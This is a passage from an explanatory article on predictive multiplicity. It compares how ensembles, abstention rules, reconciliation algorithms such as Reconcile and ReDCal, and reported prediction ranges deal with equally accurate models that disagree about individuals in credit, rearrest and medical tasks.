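Self-consistency is the share of pairs of models that agree, so it is 1 for a unanimous vote and about 0.5 for an even one. In the experiments, the ensemble abstained when self-consistency was below 0.75, which for a large ensemble means requiring a majority of about 85%. A third, simpler rule is to require unanimity.

| Votes needed to return a label | 5 members | 10 | 20 | 101 | 1,000 |
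|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binomial test at 0.05 | impossible | 9 | 15 | 61 | 532 |
| Self-consistency of at least 0.75 | 5 | 9 | 18 | 87 | 854 |
| Unanimity | 5 | 10 | 20 | 101 | 1,000 |

If 60% of the procedure's models would label someone positive, then under the binomial test an ensemble of 20 models returns a label for that person 13% of the time, an ensemble of 101 about half the time, and an ensemble of 1,000 practically always. Under the self-consistency rule, the ensemble of 1,000 practically always abstains, because two individual models agree about this person only 52% of the time. Requiring unanimity becomes stricter as the ensemble grows. If 95% of models would label someone positive, 10 models are unanimous 60% of the time, but 50 models are unanimous only 8% of the time.

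Which rule is better depends on what was wrong with the single model. If the problem was that another seed would have reversed the decision, a large ensemble with a 60% majority fixes it, and there is no reason to abstain. This is the previous section's argument for averaging. But if the data and the procedure don't support a confident decision about this person, adding members doesn't help, because it only measures the same narrow majority more precisely. The second problem seems more serious for a parole or cancer decision. Still, the binomial test's cut-off at least follows from a stated error rate, whereas 0.75 is a choice, and the right level depends on the task, according to the paper.

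A strict rule can leave many cases without a prediction. When *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* applied random forests to the COMPAS rearrest data, about half of the test cases had a self-consistency below 0.7, and nearly a quarter were close to 0.5. A cut-off of 0.75 would therefore leave almost half of the cases without a prediction. This share is much higher than in the selective-ensemble experiments, partly because the rule requires a larger majority and partly because new samples of the training data change a model in ways that a new seed does not.

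The ensemble abstained on cases that the models handled badly. On an older version of the Adult data, single random forests were wrong about 17% of people. The ensemble was wrong about 8% of the people it labeled, and the error rate among those on whom it abstained was close to 40%.

The paper also tests a way to abstain less often, called super ensembling. Each of the 101 voters is itself a bagged ensemble, so averaging removes some of the variance before the vote. Fewer people fall below the cut-off, but on Adult the error rate among those with a label rises from 8% to 14%. This method is in some tension with the objection to narrow majorities, because each bagged voter returns the majority label of its own models. A narrow majority among single models can therefore become a wide one among the voters.

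Abstention also changed the comparison between groups. On nearly every benchmark in the study, error rates differed little between groups once the analysis accounted for variance between models, even without a fairness correction. On Adult, one of two exceptions, the gap between men's and women's false-negative rates was 6.3 percentage points for single models and 4.1 with abstention. However, the second figure excludes people on whom the ensemble abstained, and it abstained more often on men.

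### Unanimity in medical imaging

Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, trained 1,500 networks on five kinds of medical image: abdominal CT scans, blood cells, breast ultrasounds, retinal scans and chest X-rays. The main experiment used 1,000 networks, 50 for each combination of image type and one of four network architectures. The 50 networks in each combination differed only in the starting values of their final layer, which the researchers set at random. Their other weights all started with the same values, learned from ordinary photographs.

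The share of images on which the 50 networks did not all agree ranged from 1.2%, for one architecture on blood cells, to 50%, for another on breast ultrasounds. By the study's main statistical criterion, all but two of the 1,000 networks were indistinguishable in accuracy from the best of their kind. But this criterion is lenient. On breast ultrasounds, where the test set has only 156 images, networks up to 16 percentage points apart in accuracy still passed. A stricter test, which compares two networks image by image, separated many more of them. For one architecture on CT scans, only 12% of the other networks were indistinguishable from the best one. So some of the disagreement may come from networks that are less accurate.

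Lockfisch and colleagues then built ensembles of two, five and ten models that return a diagnosis only if all the models agree. They call this rule intentionally simple and suggest that the binomial test may be better suited to real use. Requiring unanimity has the practical advantage of working with five models, which are too few for the binomial test at the 0.05 level to ever return an answer.

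In 18 of the 20 combinations, two ensembles of ten agreed more often than two single networks did. The improvements were modest. For example, agreement rose from 95.9% to 97.5% on CT scans with ResNet50. The exceptions were two architectures on breast ultrasounds, where agreement fell from 90.0% to 87.9% and from 89.4% to 87.0%.

The lower agreement under the unanimity rule must come almost entirely from images that one ensemble diagnosed and the other did not. Contradictory diagnoses are unlikely to be the cause, because even when single networks split evenly between two labels on an image, two ensembles of ten unanimously choose opposite labels in only about one in 500,000 pairs. Variation in whether an ensemble gives a diagnosis also appeared in the example of the person with 75% of the votes. On a small data set with unstable networks, it can outweigh the benefit of the rule.

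More accurate networks also reduce the need to abstain. Lockfisch and colleagues compared a small and a large version of one architecture. On retinal scans, the large version was 4.4 percentage points more accurate, and the share of images on which all 50 networks agreed rose by 9.9 points. On breast ultrasounds, accuracy also rose by 4.4 points, and the share of unanimous images rose by 12.8. On the other three kinds of image, accuracy and agreement both stayed almost the same.

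### Errors that every member makes

Agreement rules identify the cases on which the members differ, so they miss any case on which all members make the same mistake. Lockfisch and colleagues found many such cases among the chest X-rays, where the ensembles agreed with each other very well but were still consistently wrong about some patients.

The published figures allow a rough estimate of how many errors the networks shared. Even the best ResNet50 network was wrong on about 16.8% of the X-ray labels, but two such networks disagreed on only 3.3%. Each label records whether a disease is present, so one of the two is wrong wherever they disagree, and each was wrong alone on about 1.6% of labels. Both were therefore wrong on at least 15%, so the other network shared about nine in ten of each network's errors. For breast ultrasounds with the same architecture, the calculation gives about seven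 in ten. Adding more networks of this kind would not expose the shared errors.

Lockfisch and colleagues attribute the shared errors to systematic biases. One possible source is the labeling of the training data. The X-ray collection marks some findings as uncertain, and the researchers converted these marks to "present" for three of the five diseases and "absent" for the other two. All 50 networks learned from the same converted labels, so if the conversion was wrong for some kind of patient, they would all have learned the same wrong answer. An ensemble whose members differ only in their random seeds can't reveal a problem in what they share.

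Members can also agree on a label for different reasons. Black and colleagues prove that two networks can label everyone identically even though their gradients are unrelated almost everywhere. Many explanation methods use these gradients to measure each feature's influence. On German Credit, two networks shared on average fewer than two of their five most influential features. An applicant whom every member rejects might therefore get a different explanation from each. Averaging the members' explanations made them considerably more stable.

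### Small ensembles of language models

Counting votes discards the risk estimates behind them. Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026), in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, use the estimates to decide which cases to refer. Their consistency score for a case is

|p̄ − ½| − v

Here p̄ is the average of the members' estimates, and v is how much a member's estimate changes on average when the researchers add a little noise to the numerical form of the input. A case with an average estimate of 0.90 and an average change of 0.05 scores 0.40 − 0.05 = 0.35. The highest possible score is 0.5. If the score is below a chosen cut-off, the case goes to an expert.

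Banerjee and colleagues took language models already trained on general text and trained them further on single tasks, such as judging whether two sentences have the same meaning. For each task they kept 100 models whose error rates were within three percentage points of the best, and drew 500 random ensembles of each size from them. These are the average results for the sentence task with BERT, a small language model, as percentages of all sentence pairs:

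| Members | Errors not referred | Correct labels referred | All referrals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.8% | 12.4% | 20.7% |
| 3 | 3.6% | 19.0% | 29.5% |
| 5 | 3.2% | 19.2% | 30.0% |
| 10 | 2.9% | 19.5% | 30.6% |
| 30 | 2.7% | 19.4% | 31.0% |

Moving from one model to ten cut missed errors by more than half, but added nearly two needless referrals for each missed error it prevented. On a second task, judging whether film reviews were positive, it added more than three. Most of the change came with the first three members, which is encouraging for anyone without the resources to run thirty language models.

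The comparison makes ensembles look better than they may be, because the cut-off stayed fixed as the ensembles grew. Averaging pulls extreme estimates towards the middle, so more cases fall below the cut-off, and the referral rate rose from 21% to 31%. A single model with a stricter cut-off would also refer more cases and miss fewer errors. One would have to compare the two at the same referral rate to show how much the ensemble itself contributes.

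The noise term adds little. Banerjee and colleagues measured how well various scores ranked cases by the disagreement among all 100 models. On the sentence task, the average's distance from ½ had a rank correlation with disagreement of 0.88 for ensembles of ten, and subtracting the noise term raised it to 0.89. A single model's distance from ½ reached 0.79. That is higher than one might expect, since Black and colleagues cite earlier evidence that a network's confidence may not correlate with how consistently other networks label the same case. The single-model figure was only 0.67 on the film reviews.

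The models shared errors here too. At every ensemble size, the small ensemble and the full set of 100 models were both confidently wrong on about 1.6% of the sentence pairs, so neither referred them.

### Who decides the referred cases

None of the four studies measures how accurately or consistently people decide the cases referred to them, and Banerjee and colleagues assume that the expert is always right.

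A reviewer can improve overall accuracy without being very good, as long as they are wrong less often than the withheld labels on the same cases. Those labels were wrong about half the time on German Credit, close to 40% of the time on Adult, and 36% of the time on the sentence pairs that ensembles of ten referred.

In the two-feature example, the people on whom Models 1 and 2 disagree have a true risk of 0.5, so a reviewer who sees only the same two features will be wrong about half of them on average. Referring these people to a reviewer improves accuracy only if the reviewer can learn something new about them, for instance from an interview or a second scan.

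Referral does not guarantee consistency either. Two loan officers may reach opposite decisions on the same file, and the applicant's outcome then depends on who opened it instead of on a random seed. An officer can ask questions and reconsider, which is an advantage, but this takes time. Most organisations can manage to review 2% of cases, but the self-consistency rule would send almost half of the COMPAS cases to review, leaving much less time for each.

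Some groups are also more likely than others to have to wait for a review. On German Credit, selective ensembles of 20 models abstained on 20.5% of younger applicants and 13.0% of older ones. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* found that large differences of this kind are uncommon, and argues that abstaining unevenly may be better than predicting more arbitrarily for one group. That holds if the review is prompt and competent. Black and colleagues concede that in some high-stakes settings, getting no outcome may be worse for a person than getting an inconsistent one.

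## The case for correcting the models until they agree

Referring a disputed case to a reviewer leaves the models as they were, so they will disagree about the next similar case too. Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, propose repairing the models instead. If two models disagree about enough people, their outcomes show that at least one model is wrong and how to improve it. Behzad and colleagues contrast this with majority voting, which they regard as a compromise because the models still disagree after the vote, an objection that also applies to averaging.

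### Why one of the models must be wrong

Suppose two models' risk estimates differ by more than ε for a share α of the population. Split these people into two groups according to which model gives the higher estimate. At least one group contains a share α/2 or more of the population, and within it the two models' average estimates also differ by more than ε. The outcome has only one observed frequency in that group, so at least one model's average must be off by more than ε/2. Counting outcomes in the group is enough to find out which.

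The split by direction is essential. In the two-feature example, the models disagree about half the population, and over that half each model's estimates average 0.5, which matches the observed frequency. Neither model looks wrong until the people with a = 1 and b = 0 are checked separately from those with a = 0 and b = 1.

The correction adds the same number, Δ, to a model's estimate for everyone in the group. Δ is the observed frequency in the group minus the model's average estimate there. If the group makes up a share μ of the population, the correction lowers the model's Brier score by exactly μ · Δ². Since μ is at least α/2 and |Δ| is at least ε/2, the reduction is at least αε²/8.

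This is consistent with the earlier finding that many models can tie for best. Those models tie only within a class, such as linear classifiers or models that use only feature a, and the corrected model usually lies outside that class. The corrected model also depends on both original models, because both of their estimates are used to decide whether a new person belongs to a corrected group.

### The Reconcile algorithm

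Roth and colleagues turned the argument into an algorithm called Reconcile. The developer chooses the two tolerances, ε and α, and sets aside records with known outcomes that neither model was trained on.

1. Find everyone for whom the two estimates differ by more than ε. If they make up less than a share α of the records, stop.
2. Split them into two groups, according to which model gives the higher estimate.
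3. Compare each model's average estimate in each group with the observed frequency. This gives four values of Δ.
4. Pick the model and group with the largest μ · Δ², and add that Δ, slightly rounded, to the model's estimates for the group.
5. Return to step 1 with the corrected model.

Roth and colleagues prove three guarantees about the algorithm. It stops after at most 16(B₁ + B₂)/(αε²) rounds, where B₁ and B₂ are the two models' original Brier scores. Each correction lowers the corrected model's Brier score by at least αε²/16, which is half the earlier figure to allow for rounding. When the algorithm stops, the two models' estimates differ by more than ε for less than a fraction α of people.

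Reconcile takes four rounds on the two-feature example with ε = 0.1 and α = 0.05. At the start, all four combinations of model and group tie, each with 0.25 × 0.2² = 0.01, so the algorithm can begin with any of them. Suppose it first lowers Model 1's estimate for people with a = 1 and b = 0 from 0.7 to 0.5. Model 2 still gives them 0.3, which is more than 0.1 away, so a later round raises Model 2's estimate to 0.5. The other group takes two more rounds.

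| a | b | True risk | Model 1 | Model 2 | Average | Both models after Reconcile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Both models end exactly at their average, with the same Brier score of 0.19. Their estimates stay wrong for the people they already agreed about, at 0.3 where the true risk is 0.1 and 0.7 where it is 0.9, because Reconcile only changes estimates where the models disagree. Roth and colleagues promise only that the models will agree, and say that the corrections may stop well before the estimates reach the true risks.

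The tolerance also matters. With ε = 0.2, Reconcile would stop after two rounds, leaving one model at 0.5 in each disputed group and the other still 0.2 away.

Reconcile and averaging give the same result here only because the true risk in the disputed groups lies midway between the two estimates. If 70% of each group had the outcome instead of 50%, the two models would still be equally good, each right about one group and wrong about the other. The average would still be 0.5, but Reconcile would move both models' estimates to 0.7. On this half of the population, the average would have a Brier score of 0.25, and the reconciled models would have a score of 0.21.

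### Is averaging only a compromise?

Averaging also makes some use of the disagreement. *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (Eaton, Goel and colleagues, 2026) starts from the ambiguity decomposition, which states that the squared error of the average equals the models' mean squared error minus the mean spread of their estimates around the average. For two models, that spread is D/4, where D is the mean squared difference between their estimates. If two equally good models disagree, their average therefore has a lower squared error than either, which proves that neither gives the true risks.

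If the two models' estimates differ by more than ε for a share α of people, their mean squared difference D is more than αε², and the average beats two equally good models by more than αε²/4. Reconcile's first correction guarantees only half that improvement, even without rounding. Later corrections can add more, so averaging isn't necessarily the better method. But averaging achieves its improvement without extra labelled records, an advantage that the word "compromise" understates.

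The average of two models' predictions is always halfway between them, even if one model fits the outcomes better. Reconcile uses the outcomes to determine how far to move each model's predictions, but it moves them by the same amount for everyone in a group. If a model's errors vary randomly from person to person within the group, a uniform shift leaves that variation in place, while averaging many models reduces it. Reconcile should therefore do better when a model makes a similar error for everyone in a large group, and averaging should do better when the errors are scattered, which seems more likely for models that differ only in their random seed.

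Eaton and colleagues, who include Roth, also show that combining more models can produce agreement without reconciliation. They study stacking, which fits a regression to the outputs of k separately trained models. If R_k is the expected squared error of a stack of k models, the expected D between two independently built stacks of that size is at most 4(R_k − R_2k). For example, if going from 10 models to 20 would lower the error by only 0.001, two stacks of 10 have an expected D of at most 0.004, or a typical difference of about 0.06. They recommend doubling k until the held-out error stops falling much.

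### Reconcile in practice

Behzad and colleagues ran Reconcile 4,517 times on data about rearrest, income, credit, crime rates, moving house and commuting. The two models in each pair were of different types, were trained on separate halves of the records, or used separate sets of features, as in the two-feature example. Their Brier scores differed by at most 0.05, and their estimates differed by more than 0.2 for at least 5% of people. The researchers trained the models on 60% of the records, reconciled them on 20% and tested them on the rest.

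Every run took 1 to 7 rounds, although the theoretical limits ranged from 344 to 5,256. The lowest, median and highest Brier scores improved on every data set. In nearly all runs, no test record was left with disagreement, defined as two estimates more than 0.2 apart. Under that definition, estimates of 0.42 and 0.58 agree even if they fall on opposite sides of a decision threshold of 0.5.

To combine more than two models, Behzad and colleagues reconcile two of them, keep one of the results, reconcile it with a third model, and so on. They compared this sequential method with three alternatives, using models with a cross-validated accuracy between 65% and 70%. Its Brier score was on average 0.032 lower than that of a majority vote. It was 0.012 lower than that of either a model drawn at random for each person or one random model used for everyone.

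The vote is a weak baseline. It did worse than a random model, probably because it turns risk estimates into 0s and 1s, which the Brier score penalizes heavily when they are wrong.

The mean did much better against Reconcile than the vote had. Behzad and colleagues used the mean of the models' predictions in place of the vote for a regression task, predicting the violent crime rate of American communities, and the difference in squared error between Reconcile and the mean was +0.130. They do not state which way they subtracted, but their conclusion that Reconcile beat the vote makes sense only if negative differences favour Reconcile, so this positive one favours the mean. It is four times the size of Reconcile's advantage over the vote. They suggest that a correction can overshoot when the outcome is continuous. A uniform shift that leaves scattered errors in place could also be part of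 the explanation. As they describe the experiment, it did not compare Reconcile with averaged risk estimates on yes-or-no outcomes, which is the comparison most relevant to choosing between the two.

The case for Reconcile is stronger when some members are bad. Behzad and colleagues replaced the models in a set, one at a time, with random predictors. After two or three replacements, the vote performed close to its worst, while sequential Reconcile kept predicting well until no real model was left. This makes sense because a vote counts every member equally, while Reconcile checks each one against outcomes.

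Their theoretical result on robustness adds little at these settings. It guarantees that after reconciliation neither model's Brier score exceeds the better original score by more than 4ε + 3α. With ε = 0.2 and α = 0.05, that margin is 0.95, while predicting 0.5 for everyone gives a Brier score of 0.25.

Sequential Reconcile also adds an arbitrary choice, the order in which it reconciles the models. On the Adult income data, one order gave a final squared error of 0.155 and another gave 0.146. On COMPAS, measures of the disagreement left after reconciliation varied by more than 0.1 between some orders. An average does not depend on the order of the models, which is an advantage if the aim is to remove arbitrariness.

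### Three kinds of correction

In *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026) compare corrected models with averaged risk estimates. For each of four data sets, they kept the 25 models with the lowest Brier scores and tested three methods, alone and combined.

Pairwise reconciliation, an adaptation of Reconcile, starts with the pairs of models that disagree most. In each pair, it finds the model with the higher Brier score on the disputed group and shifts that model's estimates partly towards the observed outcomes and partly towards the average of all 25 models. It keeps the shift only if the Brier score on held-out records improves by at least a set amount.

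Local patching can also change estimates on which all the models agree. For each new person, it finds the most similar held-out records (five in the experiments) and checks whether a model's estimates for them are mostly too high or mostly too low. If so, it shifts the model's estimate for the new person by the average of those errors, provided that this does not worsen the Brier score on those records.

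When a person's outcome contradicts a confident average estimate, outlier correction flips that outcome in the training records and retrains the models. In the held-out records, it replaces the outcome with the average estimate.

The table shows changes relative to the plain average. The disagreement rate is the share of cases in which two models differ by more than 0.05, averaged over all pairs.

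| Data set | Accuracy, best single model | Accuracy, pairwise | Accuracy, all three methods | Disagreement rate, pairwise | Disagreement rate, all three methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | +0.37% | +0.28% | +0.25% | −99.7% | −98.8% |
| COMPAS (rearrest) | +0.43% | −0.73% | −0.74% | −99.8% | −99.0% |
| Folk Mobility (moving house) | −0.06% | +0.99% | +0.91% | −90.5% | −87.7% |
| Folk Travel (commuting time) | +2.61% | +2.58% | +2.42% | −96.1% | −95.6% |

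Pairwise reconciliation removes nearly all the disagreement with little loss of accuracy. It was more accurate than the average on three of the four data sets, but more accurate than the best single model on only one. On Folk Travel, where it gained most, choosing the best model would have done as well.

The main results include local error instead of Brier scores. Local error is the average absolute difference between a person's estimate and the 0-or-1 outcomes of 30 similar people. All three methods together reduced it by 3% to 11%, but majority voting reduced it by 8% to 29%. The measure rewards extreme estimates. If 30% of those people have the outcome, an estimate of 0.3 has an error of 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42, while an estimate of 0 has an error of 0.30. Lower local error is therefore weak evidence of better risk estimates.

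Local patching pushes estimates in the same direction. For people with a = 0 and b = 0, both models give 0.3, although the true risk is 0.1. With enough neighbours, about 90% don't have the outcome, so about 90% of the errors are −0.3. The method averages only the errors in the majority direction, so it lowers the estimate by 0.3, to 0. This improves the Brier score among the neighbours from 0.13 to 0.10, so the method keeps the change, although the correct estimate would score 0.09. Unlike Reconcile, local patching can act on an error that the models share, but here it turns an overestimate of 0.2 into an underestimate of 0.1. Used alone, it lowered accuracy on all four data sets. Haghighat and colleagues think that five neighbours were probably too few.

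Outlier correction is harder to justify with the argument from evidence, because it uses the models to overrule the same outcomes that Roth and colleagues use to judge them. That is reasonable if the records contain mistakes. But one in ten people with a true risk of 0.1 will have the outcome, and relabelling them trains the models to underestimate the risk. Outlier correction also made pairwise reconciliation less effective when the two were used without local patching, cutting the disagreement rate by only 57% to 67%.

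### Agreement on risk but not on the decision

Two models can estimate a patient's risk at 0.49 and 0.51 and still lead to different treatments. *Reconciling Model Multiplicity for Downstream Decision Making* (Du, Ngo and Wu, 2024) shows that Reconcile can leave such conflicts unresolved and can make decisions worse.

In a version of their example, half the patients are healthy and half are ill, and the hospital treats anyone with an estimate above 0.5. Model 1 gives healthy patients 0.4 and ill patients 0.2. Model 2 gives them 0.6 and 0.4. Model 2's estimates are higher for everyone, so Reconcile puts all the patients in one group. Half of this group is ill, which matches Model 2's average of 0.5 but not Model 1's average of 0.3, so Reconcile adds 0.2 to all of Model 1's estimates. Model 1's Brier score improves from 0.40 to 0.36. Before the correction, a hospital using Model 1 would treat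 nobody, which is the right decision for the healthy half. Afterwards it would treat the healthy patients and not the ill ones, which is the wrong decision for every patient.

Du and colleagues' alternative, ReDCal, finds groups in which the two models recommend different actions and at least one model implies a clear difference in expected loss between those actions. It corrects the model whose estimate of this difference is less accurate. It then calibrates that model separately among the people for whom it recommends each action, so that its estimates give the right expected loss. In theory, both Brier scores fall, clear conflicts between recommended actions become rare, and the loss from the decisions rises by no more than an amount the developer can make very small.

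ReDCal reduced the losses from decisions more than Reconcile did in tests on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and on images of skin lesions, where the decision was whether to treat. But it improved the Brier score less. The developer also has to specify the possible losses in advance. A hospital may be able to do that, but a company that sells one risk score to many customers may not know what they will use it for.

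### One person within a large group

All these corrections require data on people whose outcomes are already known, and the guarantees require a great deal of it. The number of records that Reconcile needs grows as 1/(α³ε²). Roth and colleagues call this remarkably small because it doesn't depend on how complex the models are. But at the tolerances Behzad and colleagues used, the general bound requires more than 50 million records to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 10% of people remain in dispute. Their largest data set had about 99,000. Reconcile worked far better in their tests than the bound implies, so the evidence that it works on data sets of realistic size comes from experiments rather than from the guarantee.

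Large groups can also hide differences between the people in them. Behzad and colleagues state a lemma meant to protect minorities. If one model is accurate for a minority, then after reconciliation the other model's Brier score for that minority should exceed the first model's original score by at most √(4ε + 3α). The lemma also requires the minority's share of the population to be at least √(4ε + 3α). At their own settings this is 0.97, so the lemma covers only groups that make up at least 97% of the population.

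The problem with the lemma remains even with smaller tolerances. Suppose 30% of a population belong to a minority with a true risk of 0.1, and another 30% belong to a second group with a true risk of 0.9. Model 1 estimates 0.1 for everyone in both groups, Model 2 estimates 0.9, and the models agree about the remaining 40%. The models are equally good, and Model 1 is exactly right about the minority. But Model 2's estimate is higher wherever the models disagree, so Reconcile treats the two groups as one. Half of the people in the two groups have the outcome, so both models end at 0.5 for all of them, the same result as averaging the original estimates.

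For the minority, Model 1's Brier score rises from 0.09 to 0.25. Under the lemma, with both tolerances at 0.001, neither model's score could exceed 0.17. The proof assumes that the more accurate model cannot get worse for the minority, but Reconcile guarantees this only for the population as a whole. The problem did not arise in Behzad and colleagues' experiment, which gave one model random predictions for a racial minority. After reconciliation, that model did almost as well for the minority as the other model.

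Roth and colleagues offer a partial remedy, which they call a contestable model. The developer attaches a fixed set of labelled records to the model, and anyone can challenge the model by naming a group. If the group is large enough and the model's average estimate for it is far enough from the observed frequency, the developer must correct the model. The number of challenges a set of records can support grows exponentially with its size. Someone could name the minority in the example and get its estimate back to 0.1. A single applicant could not challenge her own estimate this way, because a group of one is too small.

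The same gap allows manipulation. In *Adversarial Multiplicity*, Chou, Huynh and colleagues (2026) prove that someone with a sufficiently flexible model can edit it to reverse one person's prediction without changing any other scored prediction, provided no one else has the same inputs. The edited and original models then disagree about only one person, so Reconcile would stop before its first round. They also tested Reconcile against manipulators on four data sets. It resolved most of the disagreements, but the outcome favoured the manipulator more often when the opposing model was cherry-picked than when it was chosen at random.

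Roth and colleagues discuss a person they call Kasey, who is among the 1% of people about whom two reconciled models still disagree. They concede that they can say nothing about his true risk, only that few people are in his position. An organisation can therefore send such cases to a panel of experts. Alternatively, if it has kept both estimates, it could use whichever is better for him.

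## The case for keeping the models' answers apart

An organisation could keep both of Kasey's estimates and use whichever is better for him. This is one version of the view that estimates shouldn't be merged at all. Supporters of this view argue that when equally good models give a person different risks, the difference shows how much the data support, and that merging the estimates into a single figure loses this information. They disagree about what to do with the separate estimates. An organisation could report how far apart they are, pick one at random, or use the one most favourable to the person.

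### The range of estimates a person could receive

*Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* defines a person's viable prediction range as the lowest and highest risk estimates that any model in the Rashomon set gives them:

V(x) = [ min f(x), max f(x) ], taken over all f in R(ε)

In one illustration, the best model estimates a person's risk at 9.3%, and a competing model estimates it at 40.0%. The two models have nearly the same training loss (0.41 and 0.42) and AUROC (0.88 and 0.89), so this person's risk estimates span at least 30.7 percentage points. The models also agree on every person's yes-or-no label.

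To find the ends of a range, the researchers retrain a logistic regression with one extra requirement, for example that a person's estimate be at least 0.8. If the loss is still within the tolerance, a near-best model could give that person a risk of 0.8. They repeat this for eleven values between 0.01 and 0.99. With a tolerance of 1%, some near-best model moved the estimate by at least 20 points for 35.3% of people in a breast cancer data set, 51.4% in a rearrest data set and 95.8% in a sleep apnea data set. In the rearrest data, the share was 98% for Hispanic people, 49% for white people and 39% for African Americans.

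These shares describe a worst case for each person separately. The highest and lowest estimates for each person come from models trained to push that person's estimate as far as the tolerance allows, so different people's ranges come from different models. No single near-best model moved more than 3.6% of the breast cancer estimates by 20 points, or more than 1.2% of the sleep apnea estimates. One person contributes little to the average loss, so a flexible enough model can give almost anyone almost any risk. A wide range therefore reflects the choice of model class and tolerance as well as real uncertainty about the person's risk.

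Hsu and Calmon (2022), in *Rashomon Capacity*, reduce the disagreement about a person to one number. It is 1 if all models give the same estimate, and it reaches the number of possible outcomes if, for every outcome, some model is certain of it. For a yes-or-no outcome the maximum is therefore 2. The definition is

capacity = 2^C, where C = max over weights w of Σ wᵢ · D(pᵢ ‖ p̄)

Here pᵢ is model i's estimate, the weights sum to 1, and p̄ is the weighted average of the estimates. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability is from another:

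D(p ‖ q) = p · log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) · log₂((1 − p)/(1 − q))

In the two-feature example, the person with a = 1 and b = 0 gets 0.7 from Model 1 and 0.3 from Model 2. By symmetry, C is largest when the two models have equal weights, so the average is 0.5. The divergence of 0.3 from 0.5 is 0.3 × log₂ 0.6 + 0.7 × log₂ 1.4 = 0.119, and the divergence of 0.7 from 0.5 is the same. The capacity is therefore 2^0.119 = 1.09. If the models output only labels, one negative and one positive, the capacity would be 2.

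A capacity of 1.09 seems negligible for two models that recommend opposite decisions, and Hsu and Calmon concede that the values can look small even when the estimates differ a lot. They also prove that a person's capacity never depends on more models than there are possible outcomes. With a yes-or-no outcome, it depends only on the models with the lowest and highest estimates, so it can be calculated from the viable prediction range, which is easier to read. Capacity adds a different scale, on which differences near 0 or 1 count for more. A range from 0.01 to 0.41 is as wide as one from 0.3 to 0.7, but its capacity is 1.16 rather than 1.09.

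The capacity is more useful for choosing which models to show people. On the COMPAS data, Hsu and Calmon picked ten of 163 networks that together preserved most of the variation in individual estimates. They would report the disagreement in the model's documentation and let the people responsible decide how to resolve it.

### Deciding with a range

Those people still have to decide, and a supporter of averaging can reply that a range doesn't help them. Suppose the estimates of 9.3% and 40.0% were for a patient who may have ovarian cancer, and that missing a cancer is nine times as bad as operating unnecessarily. If her risk is p, the expected harm is 1 − p from operating and 9p from not operating. Both are linear in p, so someone who gives each model a weight can compare the two options using only the weighted average of the estimates, whatever their spread.

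With equal weights the average is 0.247, well above the threshold of 0.1, so the doctor should operate. The two estimates lie on either side of the threshold, but the possible mistakes are very unequal. If the lower estimate is right, operating has an expected loss of 0.907 instead of 0.837, a difference of 0.07. If the higher one is right, not operating has an expected loss of 3.6 instead of 0.6, a difference of 3. The doctor would have to give the lower estimate nearly 98% of the weight before the decision changed. With equal weights, finding out which model was right would reduce the expected loss by only 0.035 on average, so it would be worth very little delay or expense.

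This reply depends on the weights given to the models, and people who want to keep the estimates apart can deny that anyone has a good reason for choosing particular weights. That matters little for this patient, but much more for someone with estimates of 0.3 and 0.7 at a threshold of 0.5, where any departure from equal weights determines the decision. The calculation also allows only two options. If a doctor can also wait or order a test that reveals something new about the patient, knowing how uncertain the estimate is can help the doctor decide whether to do either.

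### Performance for specific persons

The EU's AI Act regulates high-risk systems, including many used in hiring, education and credit. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* argues that the Act already calls for information about disagreement between models. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy. In a request for technical standards, the European Commission explained accuracy as a system's ability to perform its intended task, which is broader than its share of correct predictions. Annex IV requires the company that develops the system to document "the degrees of accuracy for specific persons". Article 13 requires the instructions for use to describe performance for specific persons "when appropriate".

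The paper concludes that an overall accuracy figure is not enough because, if comparably accurate models disagree about someone, none of them can make a reliable prediction for that person. The Act doesn't explain how to choose the specific persons, and a provider may never learn whom its customers will assess. The paper therefore suggests that providers supply a tool that calculates a conflict ratio, the share of models that give the less common label, for anyone. If 20 of 78 models label someone high-risk, the ratio is 20/78 = 0.26. The highest possible value is 0.5. Organisations using the system would involve a human where the ratio is high, which the paper acknowledges goes beyond their current obligations.

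The legal argument is weaker than these quotations suggest. Both provisions say "specific persons or groups of persons", so a provider could plausibly comply by reporting accuracy by age or sex. Conflict is also an imperfect substitute for accuracy, because the ratio is zero when every model makes the same mistake. And the duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. An amendment postponed their start from August 2026 to December 2027 and August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026).

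The proposal is at least practical. On a simplified version of the COMPAS data, 500 decision trees trained in the ordinary way gave conflicting labels to 48% of people. An exhaustive search produced more than two million near-best trees, which gave conflicting labels to 52%. Varying the training data mattered more than training many models. However, the paper sets a loose standard for which models are comparable. In its main experiment, on employment data, the best tree was 77.6% accurate, and trees up to ten percentage points less accurate still counted as comparable.

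A supporter of averaging can also point out that the conflict ratio is calculated from an average. If v is the average of the models' 0-or-1 labels for a person, the ratio is the smaller of v and 1 − v. The paper tests the ratio on artificial data in which positive and negative cases overlap completely in one region, and takes 0.5 as the correct value there. The trees conflict in that region because each has to output a label, although the data support only a probability. The true risk there is also 0.5, so the average label would be an accurate risk estimate.

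### Telling patients how uncertain their risk is

Doctors face a similar question when they discuss a risk estimate with a patient. *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* (Riley, Collins and colleagues, 2025) recommends that every clinical model indicate how uncertain its estimates are, but it does not recommend telling patients about this uncertainty by default.

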